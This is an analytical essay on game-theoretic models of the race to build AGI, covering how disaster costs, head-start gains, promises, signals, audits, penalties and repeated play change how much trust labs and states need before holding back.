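A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing alone (T) is no longer worth more than joint restraint (R). Several recent models build the four payoffs from estimates of how much a side gains by winning and how much everyone loses in a disaster. Those estimates determine which game the two sides are in and, if it is a stag hunt, how much trust cooperation requires.

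### The head start and the shared cost

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model two countries that each choose once between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. Exactly one country will build it, and that country gets a benefit A. The other gets a smaller but still positive benefit B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers.

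| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country races** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The head-start gain is therefore:

h = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If h is larger than c, T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than h, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

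They don't calculate how much trust the coordination game requires, but it follows from their table. P − S equals h, and R − T equals c − h. Putting these into the general formula for the required belief gives:

b* = h / (c − h + h) = h/c

A country that holds back loses h whatever its rival does, because it gives up a head start if the rival also holds back and falls behind if the rival doesn't. It avoids the disaster only if the rival holds back too, which has probability b. So holding back is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids, b times c, is at least h.

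Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes h equal to 2.

| c | R | T | P | S | Game | b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 10 | 6 | −2 | −4 | −6 | Stag hunt | 20% |

The worse the disaster, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival won't race, but the required confidence never falls to zero. Even if c were 1,000, a country certain that its rival would race would do better to race too.

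### From countries to companies

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the companies in their countries. If the labs choose for themselves, both h and c change.

A company may count only a small part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose the world would lose 100, but a lab's owners would bear only 1 of that. With h at 2, the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma, although a government that counted the whole loss would need only 2% confidence in an equally responsible rival. The people who run the lab might count more than the owners' financial loss, since a catastrophe could kill them and their families. However, c in the RAND model includes war between great powers, a risk that is unlikely to arise between two labs in San Francisco.

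The head-start gain is probably smaller for companies as well. A company that comes second can still sell its own product, copy the leader's methods or hire its staff, whereas a country might, in the worst case, lose its independence. Because h and c may both be smaller for companies, it isn't clear whether companies need more or less trust than countries.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits a firm's incentive to race into three parts: the firm discounts the future, part of the hazard falls on others, and the firm wants to win the contest. Trust in a rival doesn't change the first two, because it can't make a firm more patient or make it care about harm to the public.

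### The probability of disaster

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, builds the payoffs from the probability of disaster, d. This is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Winning safely is worth W, and losing to a rival's safe AI costs W, since the winner takes from the loser. A disaster costs everyone D. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds the AI, nothing happens. The payoffs are:

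- R = 0
- T = (1 − d)W − dD
- P = −dD
- S = −(1 − d)W − dD

Racing alone is better for a lab than joint restraint if (1 − d)W is greater than dD, where d is the probability of disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as d rises past W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a 10% risk of disaster.

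The post stops there, but its payoffs also imply a required belief above that point:

b* = (1 − d)W / (dD)

This is h/c again, with (1 − d)W as the head-start gain and dD as the shared disaster cost. Unlike in the RAND model, a greater danger also reduces the head-start gain, because a victory that ends in disaster is worth nothing to the winner. The next table shows the required belief for different views of the danger.

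| Chance of disaster (d) | D = 3W | D = 9W | D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Races regardless | Races regardless | 19% |
| 15% | Races regardless | 63% | 6% |
| 30% | 78% | 26% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The post argues that most people with authority over AI take the danger seriously enough for cooperation to be possible. It cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called it "definitely non-zero". But with D at 9W, a lab that put d at exactly 10% would have to be 100% sure its rival would cooperate, and at 12% it would still have to be 81% sure. So even if all the labs were in a stag hunt by their own estimates, they could still need more trust than they are ever likely to have.

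How bad it is to lose doesn't affect where the game switches between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but it does affect the required belief, b*. With d at 30% and D at 9W, increasing the loss from W to 3W raises b* from 26% to 41%. People who dread being beaten are therefore right that this prospect makes restraint harder, even if they are wrong about which game the labs are playing.

### When labs disagree about the danger

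Both models assume the two sides agree about the danger. But suppose one lab puts d at 30%, its rival puts it at 5%, and both think a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The first lab would lose 2W by racing alone instead of sharing restraint, while the second would gain 0.5W and so would race regardless.

If the first lab knows this, its b is zero and it races too, since it expects to lose 2.7W by racing and 3.4W by holding back. If the rival had shared its fears, the first lab would have needed only 26% confidence that the rival would hold back. If it doesn't know its rival's estimate, it must allow for the chance that the rival always races.

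Evidence about the danger might change the other lab's behavior, but assurances from the worried lab wouldn't, because the other lab isn't racing out of distrust. If a test result raised the second lab's estimate of the risk of disaster from 5% to 15%, it would be in a stag hunt, although it would need to be 63% sure that the first lab would cooperate. Each lab would also have to know that the other had changed its mind. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify what each side is doing.

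Labs can also disagree about who would be safer. A lab that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls a "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in risk between the two labs. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race this way.

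Suppose each lab thinks the risk of disaster would be 20% if it won and 40% if its rival won. The average is still 30%, and D is still 9W. With the payoffs in the blog post, each lab must be 62% sure that the other will hold back, compared with 26% if each considered the other as safe as itself. The larger D is, the more a lab gains by winning instead of its rival, so the labs that worry most about a disaster can have the most reason to hurry. If a lab thinks its own risk is below 10%, it races whether or not it expects its rival to hold back, and however dangerous it considers that rival.

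### When the rival is already racing

Tan's main argument is that a shared disaster can't deter anyone once a race is under way. In his model, one side deploys AGI first and the other follows, and both suffer equally if the AI is unsafe. Each side therefore faces the same expected loss whether it leads or follows, so only the prize affects its choice.

Suppose AGI is 70% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 1, a disaster costs 9 and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is better than following if the prize is above about 1.4, but the leader expects a net gain, counting the risk of disaster, only if the prize is above 5.3. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a side deploys the AI even though it expects a net loss. If a disaster costs 90, the region extends to a prize of 40.

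The same cancellation happens in the RAND model, even though a worse disaster makes cooperation easier there. P − S equals h, so c drops out. Both models imply that a side should race if its rival certainly will, but they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, which in terms of trust means setting b to zero, and says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins.

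Whether that is right is an empirical question. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts warned of the danger. This would happen if each side was certain the other would race, if they had some trust but less than b*, or if the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work without changing any payoff if it raises b far enough. Tan accepts a similar point about monitoring. A leader that can verify that its rival is far from deployment can stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until the AI is safer. Near the end of the race, however, Tan expects monitoring to have the opposite effect, because a side that sees its rival about to win may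 deploy an unsafe system first.

The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a lab can't reduce the danger by holding back alone, which Abraham and colleagues share and list among their model's limitations. Suppose that, in their model, one racing side creates an expected loss of 3 and two create a loss of 4. With h at 2, the required belief falls from 67% to 50%. If two racing sides create a loss of 5, the required belief falls to zero, because a lab that holds back alone prevents as much damage as it gives up. Holding back alone could plausibly reduce harms that add up, such as accidents with careless products. It is less plausible that it would reduce the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, since a second one would add little to the damage.

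Tan proposes two remedies. One is a large deposit that a side forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of a disaster to align the side's choice fully with society's interest, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much if the disaster were global ruin. The other remedy is for the winner to share the prize with the loser.

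Much smaller measures would help in the RAND model, where they only have to make restraint more attractive than racing. If each racing lab expects a penalty f, the required belief becomes (h − f)/c. With h at 2 and c at 3, a penalty of 1 lowers it from 67% to 33%, and a penalty of 2 removes the need for trust. Sharing the prize so that B rises from 2 to 6 also lowers it to 33%.

### How much trust the "trust dilemma" papers imply

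Other critics of racing argue that its dangers are so great that states need only a little trust to cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* makes this argument most clearly. It accepts the usual premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack a superintelligence project before it succeeded. Its developers might also lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower, or use it to overthrow their own government.

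The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* gives 2 to a side that holds back alone and 0 to a side that races alone, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did. The text describes a trust dilemma, so these two payoffs seem to have been swapped. With R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, holding back has the higher expected payoff if a side thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

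One of the paper's own examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, although it is 80% sure that China would hold back. It would have to be at least 90% sure of that to hold back too. If the risks of war and of a coup at home raised the total danger of building from 10% to 40%, 60% would be enough. The claim that cooperation needs little trust therefore depends heavily on how large those extra dangers are, and they mostly apply to states rather than companies.

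*The Manhattan Trap* also claims that the critical probability falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. This holds in the RAND model if h stays the same, because the gap is c, but it doesn't hold in every stag hunt.

*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma and lowers two payoffs. The payoff when both states race (P) falls from 2 to 1 because a race carries many risks, and the payoff for racing while the rival holds back (T) falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. The payoffs for mutual restraint (R) and for holding back alone (S) stay at 3 and 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state gets 3 from either choice if its rival holds back and still does better by racing if its rival races, so holding back is as good as racing only if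 the state is 100% certain that its rival will hold back too.

The argument would be stronger if the paper also applied the risks to a lone racer. One reckless project also endangers both sides, and subtracting 1 from both T and S to account for this lowers the required belief to 67%. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, but considers such certainty unrealistic. It also argues that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If so, b depends partly on what the state does, which a game with simultaneous, hidden choices can't represent.

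*Who's Driving* (Young, 2025) gives labs a reason to cooperate other than fear. In its model, states and private labs have unequal resources and interact repeatedly. Those that share their results add to a common pool of knowledge, which becomes more valuable as more of them join, and any that break the rules can lose access to it. In the simple game, this would raise R and lower T.

Young gives three conditions for lasting cooperation: shared knowledge is valuable enough, inspections are affordable and punishments are credible. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which every player can see what the others have done, whereas inspections in Young's model miss a fifth of the cheating. Young's example of a consortium would also require its core members to share their model weights (a model's trained parameters). That may be a greater sacrifice than slowing down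 for a company that sells access to its models.

### Leaders and laggards

All the examples above give the two sides equal chances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading state with one that is behind. Each either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure that draws on surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing state that wins causes none. One state still wins when both pause, so pausing in this model is closer to developing with every precaution than to stopping.

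The payoffs imply that evenly matched rival states may need a lot of trust to pause. Suppose the winner takes everything, skill matters much more than luck, and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. Each state must then be 79% sure that the other will pause. If a disaster is four times as bad, 31% is enough.

Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a disaster is again twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader does better to pause even if the laggard is certain to race. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62%, but removes the danger of disaster if it wins. The laggard does better to race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

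More trust wouldn't help in this case. The leader doesn't need trust to pause, and the laggard races even though it can be sure that the leader will pause. A greater fear of disaster would change the laggard's choice. If it thought a disaster was four times as bad as a safe victory was good, it would pause too, as long as it understood that the leader was better off pausing.

The leader's caution depends on the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. In the RAND model, if the laggard raced, both sides would face the full harm, so the leader would gain nothing by holding back alone. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that lost the race might later build its own superintelligence and put everyone at risk again.

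### The cost of waiting and the size of the prize

Most of these models also assume that joint restraint has no downside, but labs would give up revenue, and the public would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. One commenter on the blog post argued that, for an individual decision-maker, fast progress could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that governments think this way but replied that the heads of AI labs very well might.

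If joint restraint sets each lab back by half the value of winning, and D is still 9W, the game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 15% chance of disaster instead of 10%. At a 30% chance of disaster, the required belief rises from 26% to 32%. A lab that puts the chance of disaster at 5% is now in a deadlock.

How much labs lose by pausing also depends on how long the pause would last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two tied firms that have gone slightly beyond the safety threshold can do better by pausing until safety catches up. If they have gone too far beyond it, the pause would last so long that both prefer to race. Labs that put off cooperation may therefore lose their shared interest in it, even as their systems become more dangerous.

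Assuming that one winner takes everything may make restraint look harder than it is. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt this assumption. AI may improve in small steps, so a lab might need a very long lead to dominate its rivals. Competitors can steal models or learn from their outputs, and states can sabotage a project that threatens them.

A joint pause is easier to sustain when there is less to gain from winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race can sustain a pause only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, 0.8 times is enough. But labs act on what they expect, so a lab convinced that the first to build superintelligence will take everything will need to trust its rivals more before it agrees to pause, even if it is wrong about the prize.

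## Whether promises and costly signals can create the trust needed

A lab that trusts its rival too little to hold back could ask it for a promise. In the stag hunt with payoffs of R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 1, a lab must be 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a rival's promise to hold back conveys no information. The rival wants the lab to believe the promise whatever it plans to do, because the lab's belief raises the rival's payoff from 1 to 10 if the rival holds back and from 5 to 8 if it races. It would therefore make the same promise either way, so the lab has no reason to change b, its confidence that the rival will hold back. The argument applies whenever T is greater than P.

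### When a promise is believable

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests for a statement about the speaker's plans. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker does best to keep its word when it expects others to believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back fails both tests. In a stag hunt, the promise is self-committing, because a lab that expects its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, but it isn't self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave.

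Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument, but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the two sides cooperate. They accept that a player can always rationally ignore talk, but people who share a language usually don't. They start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

This reply is more convincing if the labs talk before they decide. In a stag hunt, a lab chooses to race only if it doubts that its rival will hold back. If it is still undecided and expects its rival to believe its promise, it no longer has a reason to race. Aumann's argument better fits a lab that decided before it spoke. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* tests his conjecture experimentally.

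Farrell and Rabin also point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking to each other about prices, which would make little sense if such talk had no effect. However, labs that choose only once cannot punish a cheater later, as price-fixing firms can.

A promise becomes self-signalling if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose lawsuits and resignations take 3 points off the payoff of a lab that promises restraint and then races alone. That payoff, T, falls from 8 to 5, the same as P, the payoff when both labs race, so a lab that means to race no longer gains by lying. The probability a lab must assign to the other's restraint before restraint is its better choice also falls, from 67% to 44%.

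Talk helps less when labs want different kinds of restraint. A lab with a large testing team might propose strict safety standards, while the lab in the lead might prefer a freeze on research. Farrell and Rabin describe such a game, in which each player argues for the joint outcome it likes best. Both would rather agree than not, but the bargaining can use up much of what they would gain.

### Beliefs about beliefs

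A lab that is sure its rival prefers joint restraint may still race if it doubts that the rival trusts it. Each lab will hold back only if it believes the other expects it to.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) calls this problem "misunderstanding", which means doubt about what an adversary has observed or how much it trusts. The paper distinguishes this from "mistrust", which is doubt about the adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception", which is imperfect observation of its actions. A lab might release a model after two extra months of tests and think that everyone has noticed its restraint, while its rival has noticed only another release.

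Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how much damage doubts about beliefs can do. In a version with two labs, there is a 51% chance that a new technology is fairly safe, in which case each lab clearly does better to race whatever the other does. There is a 49% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the labs are in the stag hunt above. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof* uses the same two probabilities.)

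Only Lab A learns whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a message to Lab B. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each lab then sees how many messages its own computer sent and makes its choice.

1. If A's computer sent nothing, the technology is safe, so A races.
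2. If B's computer sent nothing, either the technology is safe or A's first message failed to arrive. The technology is about 99% likely to be safe, so B races.
3. If A's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message or B's confirmation failed to arrive. The message is slightly more likely to have failed, because B could send a confirmation only if the message arrived. If it failed, B races, as in step 2. A can therefore be at most 49.7% sure that B will hold back. It needs to be 67% sure, so it races, although it knows about the danger.
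4. If B's computer sent one message and heard nothing more, either that message or A's next one failed to arrive. In the first case A races, as in step 3. B can also be at most 49.7% sure, so it races.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Both labs still race after 20 confirmations, even though each knows that the technology is dangerous and that the other knows it too.

Real managers seem unlikely to reason this way after so many confirmations. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the required belief were 40%, A could hold back in step 3. There would then be an equilibrium in which A holds back whenever the technology is dangerous and B holds back whenever it has heard from A.

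More realistic communication doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all together. A single meeting of all the labs should work better than a series of private calls, because everybody hears the same words and sees the others hear them.

### Why small doubts about payoffs favour racing

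Even very small doubt about the payoffs can have a similar effect. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) study games in which each player observes the payoffs with a private error. They prove that as the errors shrink towards zero, two players with two choices each must make the risk-dominant choice. For labs in a stag hunt, joint restraint therefore survives only if b* is at most one half.

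In the RAND model, the required belief is h/c, where h is the head-start gain and c is the shared disaster cost. Suppose both labs know that h is 2, but each must estimate c from its own tests, which have small errors. If c is below 2, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a lab races if its estimate is below 2.

A lab with an estimate just above 2 would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But the rival's estimate is about equally likely to be lower or higher than its own, and a rival with an estimate below 2 races. The lab can therefore be only about 50% sure that its rival will hold back, so it races too. Both labs can work this out, so they also race at slightly higher estimates, and the same reasoning then applies to still higher ones. The process stops when c reaches 4, where being 50% sure is enough for a lab to hold back.

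If c is 3, two labs with very accurate tests can both be certain they are in a stag hunt and still race. For restraint to survive, the harm from the disaster must be at least twice the value of the head start, rather than just greater than it. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt begins at a 10% chance of disaster, but restraint survives only if the chance is at least 18%.

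A b* below one half doesn't guarantee restraint in the RAND model. For that, the labs would have to think it possible that holding back is best whatever the rival does, and the same reasoning would then spread restraint upwards from those cases. The model contains no such case, because a side certain that its rival will race always does better to race.

The result also requires that the labs be uncertain about the same thing and that each make its own errors in measuring it. They must think racing could turn out to be best regardless of what the rival does, and they must follow the reasoning through all its steps. The information they share must also be vague compared with their private information.

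Restraint is easier to sustain if the labs' doubts are unrelated, as van Damme and Carlsson show in their paper on stag hunts. Suppose each lab has a separate 5% chance of having a private reason to race, such as an ultimatum from an investor. A lab without such a reason can be 95% sure that its rival has none either, so joint restraint can be an equilibrium even when b* is 67%. If five labs must all hold back, the chance that the other four have no such reason is 81%, which is still enough. With a 10% risk per lab, that chance would be 66%, just below b*.

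Real labs probably have both shared and separate doubts. They are building similar systems, so they share doubts about how dangerous the technology is, while their doubts about a rival's finances are mostly separate. Shared doubts become more harmful as the number of labs grows. If five labs must all hold back, restraint survives only if each is willing to hold back when it is just 20% sure that all the others will.

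### What public information changes

Public information can make restraint possible again. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, analyse a game in which each player has a private signal about the payoffs and everybody sees a public one. Suppose a public report puts b* at 67%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each lab's own tests have an error of 10 points. Their equation then has only one solution, in which a lab holds back only if its best estimate of b*, based on the report and its own tests, is below about 18%. If the report puts b* at 33% instead, a lab holds back as long as its best estimate is below about 82%.

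The report has such a large effect because each lab knows its rival has read it. A lab whose own tests are reassuring may still race because it expects the report to frighten its rival into racing.

If the report has the same 10-point error as the private tests, there are several equilibria again. Two labs that read that b* is 67% may both hold back or both race, and the theory no longer determines which. Publishing a precise assessment of the danger therefore makes restraint possible where private doubts would have ruled it out, but each lab must still come to expect restraint from the other.

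An evaluator who wants labs to slow down together may do better to show the results to all of them at once. Morris and Shin note that briefings on conference calls with hundreds of participants move financial markets more than the same briefings given to each participant separately.

### Trust in the rival's preferences

A lab may not know whether its rival has the preferences of a stag hunt. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by Andrew Kydd, centers on this doubt as it arises between states. Kydd defines trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. A trustworthy state has the preferences of a stag hunt, and an untrustworthy one has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The probability that the other side is trustworthy can be called t, to distinguish it from b.

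An untrustworthy rival always races, so b can't be higher than t. But b can be lower, because a trustworthy rival may race out of fear. If a lab is 90% sure that its rival is trustworthy, but thinks a trustworthy rival would hold back only 70% of the time, b is 63%, which is not enough with the payoffs above.

The minimum trust that makes cooperation possible is therefore b*. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version of the model, both sides know how much each trusts the other, and if either has too little trust, both race. Suppose Lab A is 95% sure that Lab B is trustworthy, but B is only 50% sure of A. If that is too little trust for B to cooperate, B races, and A races because it knows B will.

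Kydd thought conflicts between two trustworthy states were probably a small share of all conflicts. For instance, if each lab has a 25% chance of being trustworthy, both are trustworthy in only 6% of cases, and in the rest at least one lab would race anyway. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute his conclusion for rivals that deal with each other repeatedly.

### When a delay reassures a rival

A lab can try to show it is trustworthy by taking a risk that an untrustworthy lab would avoid. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose largely unilateral military withdrawals from Europe eventually persuaded even suspicious American observers that Soviet aims had changed.

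Kydd's model of reassurance has two rounds. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs for it:

| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In a single round, a trustworthy player holds back only if it is at least 50% sure of its rival. Suppose two labs each start with t at 25%. In the first round, each decides whether to delay a minor product, without knowing whether the other will. In the second, each decides whether to hold back its most advanced model. A weight, α, multiplies the first-round payoffs and is lower when the product matters less.

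Suppose α is 0.75 and each lab would take a delay as proof that the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy lab that delays has a 25% chance of meeting another that delays, in which case it gets 1.5 now and 2 in the second round. It has a 75% chance of losing 0.75, so it gets 0.31 on average. If it races instead, it gets 0.19 on average, because it gains a little now but destroys the other lab's trust. The next table gives the averages for both kinds of lab.

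| | Delays | Races |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy, α = 0.75** | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| **Untrustworthy, α = 0.75** | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| **Trustworthy, α = 0.25** | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| **Untrustworthy, α = 0.25** | 0.38 | 0.13 |

At 0.75, only a trustworthy lab does better by delaying, so a delay distinguishes trustworthy labs from untrustworthy ones. A lab that sees its rival delay can raise t from 25% to 100%, and two trustworthy labs both hold back their most advanced models.

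At 0.25, an untrustworthy lab also does better by delaying, because it gives up only a small gain now for the chance to exploit its rival in the second round. A delay therefore no longer proves that a lab is trustworthy. If every untrustworthy lab copied the delay, t would stay at 25% and trustworthy labs would race in the second round. Yoder and Haynes describe an equilibrium in which untrustworthy players copy it only some of the time. If they copy it no more than one time in three, a delay raises t to at least the required 50%.

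If α is above 1, even a trustworthy lab finds the delay too risky. The delay must therefore be significant enough to deter untrustworthy labs from imitating trustworthy ones, but not so risky that trustworthy labs refuse it. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can find suitable signals however little they trust each other at first. This is true in the model, but suitable signals become harder to find as trust falls. With these payoffs and t below one half, α must lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.5 to 1 at 25% trust, but only 0.10 to 0.11 at 5%. Two labs with very little trust would have to agree almost exactly on how much the first delay mattered. Yoder and Haynes also found in their experiments that low initial trust made cooperation less common.

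A signal can be costly without being informative. In this example, both kinds of lab gain 2 in the second round if a trustworthy rival trusts them. A lab that wasted money would prove nothing, because an untrustworthy lab would be willing to waste just as much. A delay can separate them because an untrustworthy lab gives up more by delaying, namely the chance to race against a restrained rival. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) states the general condition that trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

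The rival must also know that the delay was voluntary. A lab whose training run has failed gives up nothing by announcing a delay, whatever its intentions. Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence of a willingness to cooperate, especially if an outsider can confirm that the model was ready.

### Evidence and payment in place of trust

Labs can also use devices that reduce the need for trust or give them better evidence. The next table shows how several devices change the required belief when R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 1.

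| Device | What changes | b* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67% |
| Audit or verification before the choice | b | 67% |
| Penalty of 2 for racing alone | T falls to 6 | 50% |
| Penalty of 2 for any racing | T falls to 6, P to 3 | 33% |
| Penalty of 2 for racing alone, paid to the other lab | T falls to 6, S rises to 3 | 33% |
| Outside compensation of 2 for holding back alone | S rises to 3 | 50% |
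| Conditional commitments with a slow response | T falls to 6.5, S rises to 3 | 36% |
| Conditional commitments with an instant response | T falls to 5, S rises to 5 | 0% |

A conditional commitment binds a lab to hold back unless its rival races. If the lab can respond instantly, neither lab can race against a restrained rival, so S and T both equal P. The labs then have nothing to lose by holding back. This works even in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise or a signal would not. If the response comes late, each lab is exposed to a racing rival for a while. The slow response in the table moves S and T only halfway to P.

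The wording of the commitment matters because two labs that each promise to slow down once the other has done so could both wait forever. They need a common starting date, or an agreement that takes effect when the last lab signs. Each lab must also be able to see what the other is doing and be unable to back out of the commitment.

Audits and verification provide evidence about the rival's conduct, which changes b but not b*. Suppose an auditor correctly reports whether a rival is holding back 90% of the time. A favourable report raises b from 50% to 90%, or from 20% to 69%, both above the required 67%. But it raises b from 10% to only 50%, so a very suspicious lab would need a more accurate audit or a second one. The report must also arrive before the lab chooses.

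Penalties also require evidence. If inspectors catch only half of the labs that race, a penalty of 2 for any racing is worth only 1 on average, which raises the required belief from 33% to 50%. A lab must also believe that the inspectors are competent and that somebody will collect the penalty. These beliefs may be easier to justify than trust in a competitor, because an inspector doesn't gain by winning the race.

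States have accepted intrusive monitoring. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cites the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory to observe military activities. But Clifton warns that transparency can make threats more effective. In the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, a driver has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other can't see it happen. Similarly, a lab that could prove it was committed to racing might use that proof to pressure its rivals into giving way.

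## What repeated play asks a lab to believe about its rivals

AI labs choose repeatedly between racing and restraint. They release new models every few months, watch each other's releases and can respond to what they see. A lab that races today may therefore do worse later because its rivals respond, and this can make joint restraint an equilibrium even if every round is a prisoner's dilemma. Unless stated otherwise, the examples in this section use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in each round.

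### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose two labs know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, they have no later rounds to affect, so they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both race. In the ninth, both know they will race in the tenth whatever happens, so holding back earns no reward and both race again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, leads them to race in every earlier round too.

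The argument requires each lab to be certain that the other will follow it to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a slight chance that the rival is less rational can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the rival either races in all ten rounds or cooperates by holding back until the other lab races. A lab that holds back until its rival races, but always races in the tenth round, gets 32 against a cooperative rival and 9 against one that always races. A lab that races throughout gets 14 and 10. Holding back at first is therefore better if the rival is more than about 5% likely to be cooperative.

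Cooperation can also survive a known end if the last round isn't a prisoner's dilemma. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that players can sustain cooperation in earlier rounds if the final round has several equilibria, because they can threaten to move to a worse one. Suppose the labs play one prisoner's dilemma and then the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 1. They plan to hold back in both rounds, but to race in the second if either raced in the first. A lab that races in the first round gains 2 in that round but then gets 5 instead of 10 in the second.

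To follow this plan, a lab needs to be only 25% sure at the start that its rival will follow it too, rather than race in both rounds. In the stag hunt alone, it would need to be 67% sure. The earlier round lets the lab learn whether its rival is following the plan while giving up only 1 point of payoff. So expecting the final stage of AI development to be dangerous enough to be a stag hunt can help labs cooperate now.

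### How much the future must matter

Labs cannot use backward induction if they never know which round is the last. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a lab gives the next round relative to this one. If there is a 90% chance of another round and the lab values that round 95% as much as this one, δ is about 0.86.

The simplest way to use the future as a threat is grim trigger: a lab holds back until its rival races once, and then races for ever. If both labs follow this strategy, each gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that breaks the agreement gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

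R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ must be at least 0.5. A milder punishment needs a higher δ. If the labs race for only two rounds after a breach and then return to restraint, a cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so δ must be at least 0.62.

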